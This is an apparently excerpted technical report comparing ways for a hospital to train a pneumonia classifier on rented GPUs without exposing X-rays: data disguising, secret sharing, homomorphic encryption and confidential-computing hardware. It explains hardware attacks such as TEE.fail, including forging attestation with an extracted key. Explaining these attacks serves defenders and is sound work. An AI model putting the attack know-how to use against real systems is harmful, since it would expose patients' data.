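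DECOY adjusts the values in five steps. It uses a simple model to predict the values from the public inputs and subtracts those predictions, reshapes what remains into a bell curve, and evens out the spread in all directions. It then applies the secret rotation and divides each record by its length. The last step removes the information that column lengths reveal in Disguised-Nets. The owner can undo the first four steps but has to use an average length in place of the true ones, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

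Segalini and colleagues prove that if the reshaped values follow a perfect bell curve and the encoder and decoder are exact inverses, no attack can guarantee a lower error than guessing the average value for every record. This holds even if the provider knows the overall distribution of the hidden values. The proof constructs other datasets that would have produced the same encoded records, so any attack must be badly wrong about at least one of them. These datasets must have the right overall distribution but need not fit the public inputs, so a provider who knew that admissions rise on smoggy days might be able to rule some of them out.

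Real data also don't follow a perfect bell curve. In the four datasets tested, the lengths varied by 19 to 45 per cent of their average before the last step, against 12.5 per cent in the ideal case. Still, against two versions of DECOY, attacks that used only the known range did no better than guessing the middle on any of the four datasets. A third version did worse on heartbeat recordings, at 0.79. Accuracy was usually good, but a fourth version was so unstable in one test that its predictions were far worse than guessing.

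DECOY is still vulnerable when original records leak along with their encoded versions, because the encoding is the same for every record and a network can learn to reverse it. On recordings of brain activity during finger movements, a provider with two leaked pairs could reduce the reconstruction error only to about 0.85 for DECOY, compared with 0.12 for an older method. With 128 leaked pairs, the error fell to about 0.02 for both the older method and one of the strong versions of DECOY.

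The pneumonia job would need the reverse of what DECOY provides, since the X-rays are the inputs and the value to predict is a single diagnosis. Adapting the method to images would mean reshaping the pixels of every block into a bell curve and discarding each block's length, which is roughly its brightness. This could hide the sign of pneumonia that the network has to find, which is often a faint bright patch on the lung.

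## Training on encrypted or secret-shared data

Image disguising leaves some structure in the data because an ordinary network can't learn without it. Cryptography can hide the data far more thoroughly, but the provider must also change how it trains. The provider still does the additions and multiplications of ordinary training, but on numbers it cannot read. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several servers hold fragments of every number and compute together. In homomorphic encryption, a single server computes directly on ciphertext. Both methods can hide the X-rays, diagnoses, gradients and weights, but they make training much slower.

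### Splitting numbers into shares

Suppose the hospital wants three servers to work with the pixel value 7 without learning it. It picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 52 and 81, and then chooses a third so that the total is 7 modulo 100, which means that only the last two digits count. The third number is 74, because

52 + 81 + 74 = 207, which leaves 7.

Each server gets one of these numbers, called a share. The server with 52 learns nothing, because the other two shares could bring the total to any value. Even two servers that combine their shares learn nothing without the third.

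The servers can add secret-shared numbers without exchanging messages. If the hospital splits a second number, 5, into 30, 90 and 85, each server adds its share of 5 to its share of 7 and keeps the last two digits. The results are 82, 71 and 59. They add up to 212, and its last two digits are 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because

7 × 5 = (52 + 81 + 74) × (30 + 90 + 85) modulo 100

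expands into nine products. The first server can calculate 52 × 30, but 52 × 90 combines its share with one from the second server. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021), a system for training on shared data, gives each server two shares of every number. The first server holds 52 and 81, the second 81 and 74, and the third 74 and 52. Together they can now calculate all nine products, and their results are 70, 35 and 30, which add up to 135 and leave 35.

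Each server now has only one share of the answer but needs two for the next multiplication. It therefore adds a random number to its share and sends the result to a neighbour. The three servers' random numbers cancel out, so the answer does not change. Every layer of the neural network involves multiplication, so the servers keep exchanging data throughout training.

Functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, require the servers to exchange more messages. The servers have to act on a number's sign without learning it, so they convert their shares of the number into shares of its binary digits and compute on those shares together.

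The method is safe only if the servers keep their shares apart. When each server holds two shares, any two servers can recover every pixel. The first and second, for example, together hold 52, 81 and 74. Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) point out in *Beyond Latency* that it is hard to rule out such cooperation when one provider controls all the servers. Tan and colleagues put their three servers in the same AWS region, which gave them a fast network. A hospital that did this would rely on AWS not to combine the shares. Renting from three unrelated companies would be safer, but the messages would travel further, and a government could still order two of the companies to hand over their shares.

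### Calculating on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server, and the data owner, such as a hospital, keeps the only decryption key. The server can add and multiply the encrypted numbers, and the owner decrypts the result to get the correct answer. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allowed an unlimited number of these operations.

These schemes add a little random noise to each number, which makes the encryption secure. As a simplified example, suppose a scheme stores each number as 1,000 times its value plus some noise, under a mask that only the key removes. Beneath the mask, 7 might be 7,002 and 5 might be 5,003. Their sum is 12,005, which still rounds to 12. Their product, divided by 1,000 to restore the scale, is

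7,002 × 5,003 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 35,031.

This rounds to 35, but the noise has grown to 31. Squaring the result in the same way gives about 1,227,171, which rounds to 1,227, while the correct answer is 1,225.

The server therefore has to refresh its ciphertexts from time to time, a step called bootstrapping. It runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new ciphertext of the same number with less noise. The server never sees the number, but bootstrapping takes a lot of computation.

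A server that can only add and multiply can compute only polynomials. Polynomials can only approximate ReLU because it has a sharp corner at zero, and closer approximations take more multiplications and therefore more ciphertext refreshing. Researchers often change the network instead. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) replaces ReLU with z² + z, which needs only one multiplication.

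### Training a whole network

*SecureML*, published in 2017, was an early system for training networks on data split between two servers. *CRYPTGPU* moved this kind of calculation onto GPUs. Tan and colleagues used it to train a reduced version of the image network AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. A batch of 128 images took 11.3 seconds, about 1,100 times as long as the 0.0099 seconds needed for ordinary GPU training. Across their five tests, training was about 600 to 1,600 times slower than usual.

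At that speed, 100 passes over the photographs would take about 10 days, whereas Tan and colleagues estimate that an earlier system, Falcon, would have needed more than a year. The servers exchanged about 7 GB per batch, which would come to roughly 545 TB for the whole run. At the AWS prices that Huang and colleagues use, renting the three machines would cost about $2,600 and transferring the data about $11,000. Huang and colleagues also found that data transfer accounts for most of the cost of running trained models with MPC.

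Smaller models are much more practical. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) trained a model to detect signs of disease in measurements of individual cells. Three servers made 20 passes over the data in about 20 minutes on a 5-gigabit network and about 45 minutes on a 1-gigabit one. The hospitals could disconnect after supplying the shares. In a separate test on leukaemia, the model's estimates of the proportion of cancerous cells were off by 1.0 percentage point on average, compared with 0.8 for ordinary training.

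Training a whole network under homomorphic encryption is at an earlier stage. *ReBoot* (2025) notes that previous work had mostly trained simpler models or only the last layer of a network. *ReBoot* trained small networks without help from the data owner during the run. When Mihara tested its software on an ordinary processor, one pass over 1,008 handwritten digits took an hour.

Mihara's own software runs on a gaming GPU, an RTX 4090. It trained a network on encrypted data, making ten passes over 4,800 digits in 49 minutes, and reached 90.35 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.41 per cent without encryption. But the network had only about 6,800 weights, and a laptop could probably train it on unencrypted data in a few seconds. The hospital's ResNet-50 has about 3,700 times as many weights.

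### Fine-tuning small adapters

Most of a large language model can stay unencrypted if the model is public. In LoRA fine-tuning, only the data and the small set of added weights, often called an adapter, need protection. Three recent systems use this approach.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the calculation between two servers, one run by the data owner and the other by the provider, so the provider cannot collect both shares by itself. A third party, which must not collude with either side, supplies random numbers in advance. The data owner runs the first layers on its own computer, and the two servers use shares to train adapters for the last eight layers.

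*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption throughout, so the data owner can disconnect after uploading the data. It replaces softmax, which language models use to set how much attention each word gets, with a function that is easier to calculate under encryption.

In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues, 2025), the server only multiplies encrypted data by public weights. The data owner decrypts each result, computes the non-linear functions and the adapter, and re-encrypts the output for the next layer. Decrypting and re-encrypting removes the encryption noise without bootstrapping, but the data owner has to stay connected during training.

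| System | Model | Text in one training step | Time for the step | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, two A100 GPUs | RoBERTa-large | 32 sentences averaging 17 tokens | 1 minute | 0.11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, one H200 GPU | A 2-layer language model | 16 texts of 128 tokens | 11 minutes | 0.32 |
| Frery and colleagues, one laptop GPU | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 tokens | 58 minutes | 216 |

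*VeilTune* is the most practical of the three. In one test, it trained an adapter on 32 film-review sentences in 2.5 hours and reached 86.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 per cent without encryption. Each side exchanged 3.9 TB of data. The same job took 27.7 hours over a slower long-distance connection. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably take a minute or two. In an earlier study, training all the model's weights with MPC took 65.9 hours and 67.4 TB of data, though on different hardware.

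Some of *VeilTune*'s traffic savings come from a rounding shortcut that *SecureML* also used. The servers store fractions as large whole numbers and have to scale the result back after each multiplication. Each server can round its own share without sending a message, but occasionally the result is badly wrong. *VeilTune* detects the very large gradients that follow and cancels the update, without either side learning of it. It cancelled about 10 per cent of the steps on short sentences and half on longer reviews, with little effect on accuracy.

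*SecP-Tuning* (2025) also saves traffic, by avoiding gradients. It adjusts the model's prompt by trial and error, which cut the time for one update over a slow connection from 7,287 seconds to 211. But it needs many more updates, and Xie and colleagues report that it took 8.8 hours on the film-review task, more than three times as long as *VeilTune*.

*FELID* also had accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and it was eight times as fast as the previous method on the same GPU. Bootstrapping took about 407 of the 651 seconds for each batch. Fine-tuning a model with only two layers would still take more than two days for five passes over 1,000 texts.

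*The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, with homomorphic encryption would take about 74 minutes per example on an H200. That estimate is based on the method that *FELID* improved on. If *FELID*'s eightfold speedup also applied to this model, each pass over 1,000 examples would still take about six days.

### What the provider still learns

Mihara lists what remains public when a training job is encrypted: the network's design and layer sizes, the batch schedule, the training settings, the running time and the resources used. From these, a provider can estimate the size of the dataset and recognise the kind of model. But a well-designed system performs the same steps whatever the images show, so the running time does not reveal their content.

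*VeilTune* reveals the number of tokens in each text example, which might distinguish a short discharge note from a long case history. The data owner can hide the lengths by padding every text to the same length, but the servers then have to process the padding too.

Encryption also doesn't protect what the finished model reveals. Under homomorphic encryption, only the hospital can decrypt the weights, but if it publishes the model or uploads it in plaintext to run it, anyone with the weights can try membership inference and the other attacks on trained models. *VeilTune* gives the adapter to the provider by design. An adapter trained on only 32 examples could be especially revealing, because attackers have recovered training images from classifiers trained on similarly small datasets. The hospital could add differential privacy, but that requires clipping each example's gradient, a non-linear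 calculation that is slow under encryption.

Showing the data owner intermediate results during training can expose the provider's secrets. Xie and colleagues examined three earlier systems, including *SecP-Tuning*, that reveal some of the model's internal values or answers to the data owner. Using the internal values for 32 examples, a data owner could copy the provider's adapter closely enough to match its answers on 99.2 per cent of test inputs.

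Xie, Frery, Mihara, Tan and their co-authors all assume honest-but-curious servers. A malicious server could alter its calculations and damage the model without reading any of the X-rays.

### Which jobs are practical now

The pneumonia classifier is still too large. Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of running a finished ResNet-50 on images of 224 by 224 pixels. With MPC, two servers at different sites processed about 0.81 images per second over a 50-gigabyte-per-second connection, including the preparation. Thirty passes over the hospital's 100,000 X-rays would take

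3,000,000 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 3.7 million seconds, or 43 days.

Running the network over a 1-gigabyte-per-second connection would take 96 days. Homomorphic encryption needed about 164 seconds per image, which comes to almost 16 years on one GPU. A hundred GPUs could cut that to about two months, but memory would be a problem, because the largest layer alone would need about 228 GB. These figures cover only running the network, and training would also require computing gradients and updating weights. *CRYPTGPU* could not train a ResNet because it had no secure version of batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the averages of each batch.

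Encrypted training is affordable for small jobs, but a hospital usually doesn't need to rent GPUs for those. It could train Mihara's digit network, or the last layer of a ResNet-50, on an ordinary computer without showing the data to anyone. Encrypted training is therefore most useful when several parties have secrets to protect. Hospitals that each have a few patients with a rare disease could train a small model on all their records with a few hours of computing, provided that the companies running the servers did not combine their shares. A hospital and a provider could also use *VeilTune* to adapt a language model on a few dozen short texts, if the hospital has a GPU server and accepts that the provider will keep the adapter.

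## Secure hardware that shuts the provider out

Confidential computing avoids most of the slowdown of encrypted training. The chips decrypt the X-rays and train on them at close to normal speed, but they block the machine's owner from looking inside. The hospital has to trust the companies that made the chips more than the company that runs them. It also has to check remotely that the chips are genuine and correctly set up.

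### A confidential job, step by step

The hospital encrypts its X-rays on its own computers, keeps the key and uploads the encrypted files. It rents a confidential virtual machine, which runs only on a processor with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts what the virtual machine writes to main memory, using a key that the hypervisor never has. An administrator who copied that memory from the host would get only ciphertext.

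The GPU has its own safeguards. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that it runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA and closes most of the channels through which a host normally controls it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested this by trying to read all 4,194,304 positions in an H100's main control area from the host. About 8 per cent returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 (0.02 per cent) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what those 1,042 positions are for.

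The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU then establish a shared secret, using a key exchange that does not reveal it to eavesdroppers. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret, 32 of them for bulk data.

The hospital still has to use attestation to check that it is dealing with a real GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. The hospital's software sends the GPU a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The GPU returns a signed report with up to 64 measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The software checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA, asks an NVIDIA service whether the certificates have been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The processor produces a similar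 signed report on the software the virtual machine loaded at startup.

A key server on the hospital's premises checks both reports. If they match the expected values, the server sends the data key in a form that only that virtual machine can open. Otherwise, it withholds the key, so the provider cannot decrypt the files.

Training then runs with the same code as on an ordinary machine. The virtual machine decrypts a batch of X-rays in its protected memory, but the GPU cannot read that memory directly. So the virtual machine encrypts the batch again and puts it in a shared staging area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the batch from there and decrypts it. A tag on each message exposes tampering, and a counter stops anyone from resending an old message.

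Gu and colleagues say that the data is in plaintext inside the GPU, while Asad and Grunseid describe GPU memory as encrypted. In both accounts, the host cannot read it. The memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, so probing it would probably destroy the chip.

The program should encrypt every checkpoint and the final weights with the hospital's key before saving them, because the hardware doesn't protect anything the program writes to ordinary storage in plaintext. After the program saves the final weights, the GPU wipes its memory and destroys the session keys.

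Some details of the job remain visible. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of their metadata readable, and that timing could reveal the size of some transfers. A malicious host might also reorder or repeat some commands. Gu and colleagues could not inspect the path that carries datasets and weights, because NVIDIA's CUDA software, which programs use to run calculations on the GPU, is closed source. They expect that path to be encrypted, but it seems nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm this by reading the code.

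### Which links each generation of chip protects

A job on one GPU needs protection only for the processor's memory, the GPU and the link between them. A job on several GPUs may also send gradients or activations over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections, and attackers have rebuilt images from such data. Protection for these connections came later than protection for single-GPU jobs.

| System | Processor to GPU | GPU to GPU |
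|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200), one GPU | Encrypted | No such link in use |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell (B200), up to eight GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA calls the eight-GPU mode on Hopper "Protected PCIe". A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes it as a deliberate trade-off between performance and security. According to the reply, an attacker would struggle to obtain equipment that can decode NVLink and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These are reasonable obstacles for a visiting technician, but a determined provider could spend months on the problem using its own machines. Anyone training on patient data across several Hopper GPUs is relying on these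 obstacles, because the mode doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic.

Blackwell can also do without the bounce buffer if the processor and firmware support a newer standard for connecting devices securely. Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's latest generation, extends the protected area to a whole rack, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026). NVIDIA says the rack is in full production.

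Training across several servers remains awkward. Large clusters normally let network cards read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this. The data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, over the slower encrypted path. They did not measure the slowdown.

### What the protection costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid provide the best training figures. They trained language models on a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor, and changed only whether the confidential features were on between runs.

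| Model | Normal time | Confidential time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

They attribute the whole slowdown to encrypting traffic between GPUs, because arithmetic inside each GPU ran as fast as before. Even the largest of these slowdowns is tiny compared with the slowdown from training on secret shares.

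The hospital's ResNet-50 fits on one GPU, so it would not pay for encrypted NVLink. Moving the images would probably not slow it down either. A prepared X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels takes about 0.6 MB at 4 bytes per number. Small transfers are slower on the encrypted link to the GPU, but a batch of X-rays is a large one. The lowest speed that Asad and Grunseid report for large transfers is 3.5 GB per second, which gives

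3,500 MB ÷ 0.6 MB ≈ 5,800 X-rays per second,

and a single GPU would probably train on fewer than that.

Launching work on the GPU is more likely to slow training. Each launch took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A training step that launched 500 small GPU programs would therefore take 6 milliseconds longer, which adds 7.5 per cent to an 80-millisecond step but 30 per cent to a 20-millisecond one. This estimate assumes that the GPU waits for every launch, which it often does not have to do. To limit the slowdown, the hospital should use large batches and software that bundles many launches into one.

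Benchmarks of trained models on similar hardware disagree widely. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98 per cent of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1 to 3 per cent on well-configured systems, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software not adapted to confidential mode.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two language models on Google Cloud. At a fixed request rate, they report throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, calculated as a share of the slower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, found much larger throughput overheads on an H200, from 63 per cent for single requests down to 35 per cent for batches of 64. Much of the variation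 probably comes from the software. A hospital should time a few hundred steps of its own job with and without confidential mode before it budgets for the rest.

### Masking data for an ordinary GPU

Before GPUs had a confidential mode, researchers tried to combine an ordinary GPU with an enclave, a small secure area in the processor. The enclave is too slow to train a large network, but most of the computation in a network is linear. The enclave can add random noise to the data, have the GPU do the linear steps, and then remove the effect of the noise.

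Suppose the weights are (2, 3) and an image has two pixels, (0.2, 0.9). The correct result is 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.1. The enclave adds the noise (5, −4) and sends the GPU (5.2, −3.1). The GPU returns

2 × 5.2 + 3 × (−3.1) = 1.1.

The noise alone would have given 2 × 5 + 3 × (−4) = −2, so the enclave subtracts −2 and gets 3.1. The enclave itself has to compute nonlinear functions such as ReLU.

Calculating the effect of the noise takes as much work as the original step. For a finished model, the owner can do it in advance because the weights stay the same, but during training they change after every batch. DarKnight, published in 2021, avoids this problem by blending several images with one set of noise. It sends the GPUs one more blend than there are images, and the enclave solves a small set of equations to separate the results. Each GPU receives only a noisy blend of images. However, the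 privacy proof holds only if a limited number of GPUs pool their data, and a provider that owns them all can pool everything. DarKnight also leaves the weights readable, giving the provider white-box access to the model.

3LegRace (2022) and Delta (2024) instead split each image between the enclave and the GPU. The enclave keeps a simplified version, which holds most of what a person would recognise, and the GPU receives the remaining detail with noise added. Delta also reduces each remaining value to one of two levels. Both offer differential privacy for the part the GPU receives, with much less noise than the whole image would need. Accuracy suffers on tasks that depend on fine detail, because the noise obscures it.

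Tempo (2024) also tries to hide the weights, using secret permutations. A permutation alone would be weak protection because it reorders numbers without changing them, so the brightest pixel in an X-ray stays the brightest. Hidden No More, a 2025 attack by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, recovered users' prompts almost perfectly from shuffled internal values of language models whose weights are public. It did not target Tempo, and a customer's private weights would make such an attack harder.

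All four designs also depend on the enclave, which holds the noise and the original images. Anyone who can read the enclave's memory can undo the masking.

### Attacks that read protected memory

Three attacks published in 2025 read memory that secure hardware is meant to protect. They use an interposer, a small circuit that an attacker places between a memory module and its slot so that the signals pass through it. Recent server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. An attacker who knows some of the values a program has written can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts and use it to recognise secret values.

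Reading whole X-rays this way would be laborious, because the attacker would need a dictionary entry for every small group of pixels at every address. A cryptographic key is a much easier target, because a program uses it in a few predictable steps.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for current machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. With both, the team extracted a key from an Intel processor that Intel's own checks rated as fully trusted and up to date. Intel's attestation relies on that key, so they could then sign reports for any machine, including one with no protection. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of the attack as taking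 three minutes.

The researchers passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer alongside a forged processor report, then ran the work without protection. The hospital's key server would accept both reports and send the data key, exposing every X-ray to an ordinary machine. The attacker would not need to tamper with the machine the hospital rented, because a key taken from one processor can be used to forge a report for another. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key, and use the key later somewhere else.

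Other attacks need no access to the hardware, only control of the host's software.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | An interposer on older DDR4 memory | Keys from Intel enclaves, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer on DDR4 memory, fitted during brief physical access | Reading and writing in Intel enclaves; breaks AMD's attestation |
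| TEE.fail (2025) | An interposer on current DDR5 memory and control of the operating system | Forged Intel attestation; signing keys from AMD virtual machines |
| T-Time (2025) | Control of the host and a modified hypervisor | Data from code whose running time depends on secrets |
| TDXRay (2026) | Control of the host | Data inferred from how a program uses memory |

The Battering RAM interposer, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. SecurityWeek reports that it does not work on DDR5 memory, but that the researchers think a more advanced one might.

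Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) acknowledges that a malicious host can draw inferences from how a program uses memory, but says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance. Training code may be partly exposed, because a program that decodes a compressed image does less work on plain areas than on detailed ones, so its memory use could reveal something about the image. The hospital could decode its X-rays on its own computers and upload them as encrypted grids of pixels, which would take more storage but make every image look alike to the host.

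A provider that also manages the customer's software may not need an attack. Schambach and colleagues point out that the administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can use a standard command to open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine, with full administrator rights. Their system releases keys only to the training program, after checking its fingerprint, and disables the tools that copy memory. A simpler remedy is for the hospital to control the cluster software itself and leave out any remote login that the provider could use.

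### Whether the provider counts as a physical attacker

Intel and AMD have both declined to treat the interposer attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access. It says it will not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, but points to an optional mode on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel repeats this position on the later attack in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

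NVIDIA's documents are less consistent about physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. They specify that interposers on links such as PCIe and DDR memory must not leak data, and TEE.fail's attack on the processor's memory was much like this. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says without qualification that confidential computing does not cover physical attacks. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* says that the researchers told NVIDIA of their findings in June 2025.

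Excluding physical attacks makes sense if the attacker is a stranger, since data centres have guards, cameras and locked cages. But the hospital is using this hardware to keep out the provider, which employs the guards. Chuang and colleagues similarly criticise the chips' designers for relying on the operator for physical security when many customers buy the chips so that they need not trust the operator.

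The protection depends on who within the provider misbehaves. A remote administrator cannot fit an interposer, and a technician in the server hall usually does not control the operating system, so at a large cloud company TEE.fail would take two people with different jobs, or one with unusual access. At a small provider, one engineer may have both kinds of access. The company as a whole has both, and a government could order it to cooperate. Battering RAM also lists rogue employees, police and tampering with memory modules before delivery as realistic routes of attack.

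This is still a large improvement on an ordinary rented machine, where reading the X-rays may take one command that leaves no physical trace. An honest-but-curious provider learns little from a confidential job, because it would have to attack its own machines to read the X-rays.

Better encryption could remove the weakness in principle, but Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. Some services now accept reports only from processors known to be in a trusted building, and Intel says that the owners of a platform can identify themselves during attestation. This stops a stranger from passing off a machine at home as a cloud server, but it does not help a customer worried about the owner of the building. Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, concluded in its *T-time attack analysis* (2025)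 that the attack did not affect its products because it trusted its cloud providers not to tamper with the hypervisor. That reasoning is circular if the secure hardware is meant to remove the need to trust the provider.

### Releasing weights only to approved machines

Attestation can protect the hospital's X-rays, and it can also protect the finished model from the theft described earlier. Suppose the hospital wants three clinics to run the pneumonia network on machines it does not control. It can send them encrypted weights and release the key only to machines that pass attestation.

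In September 2026, OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing model weights only to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The machine requesting the weights gets a single-use challenge from a key broker, a server that protects the weights' key. The processor, and the GPU if the owner requires it, then sign reports that tie together the challenge, a fingerprint of the running software and a key for the reply. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and that the certificates have not been revoked. If both checks pass, it encrypts the weights' key for that workload. The owner can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

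OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers at Azure and Google Cloud. The standard is only a developer preview, and the public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program, with invented reports and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the logic of the protocol but skip the GPU's cryptography, so passing them gives a developer no evidence about the machine that will hold the weights.

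Forged reports are as much of a problem here as they are for the X-rays, because the broker cannot distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen key. Withdrawing access also does not protect decrypted weights that someone has already copied.

Several parties could still defeat the protection. Intel or AMD certifies the processor and NVIDIA certifies the GPU, and NVIDIA also publishes the reference values that a good GPU should match. Whoever runs the key broker could approve the wrong machine, so the hospital should run the broker itself or choose a company with no ties to the provider. NVIDIA also warns that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious software image, a flaw in the program inside the virtual machine, or a program that writes private data to its own logs. A pretrained model whose code hides X-rays in the weights would work just as well on protected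 hardware. The provider can also switch the machine off, which stops the job but does not expose the data.

### Where a customer can rent it

Availability is growing but patchy. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists eleven companies that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud, Lambda and Nebius, though customers may not be able to order it from all of them yet. AWS, whose SageMaker service the hospital uses, is not on the list. Google Cloud is not on it either, but it already rents out a confidential machine with one H100, the kind that Wang and colleagues tested. They ran it with Secure Boot, which checks the software that loads at startup, turned off, so renting a suitable machine does not guarantee that it is configured correctly.

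One H100 would be enough for the pneumonia network. The hospital would have to give up a managed service, write its own training script, and run the key server that controls access to the X-rays. Many hospitals lack the expertise to run a key server, and a hospital that paid its cloud provider to do it would give the provider the key.

Companies that train the largest models need many servers and have fewer choices. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" to them as a way to protect models on other companies' infrastructure, including neoclouds. A protected Vera Rubin rack would cover 72 GPUs, compared with eight in a Blackwell server. However, a training run that spans several racks still has to send its gradients across the provider's network.
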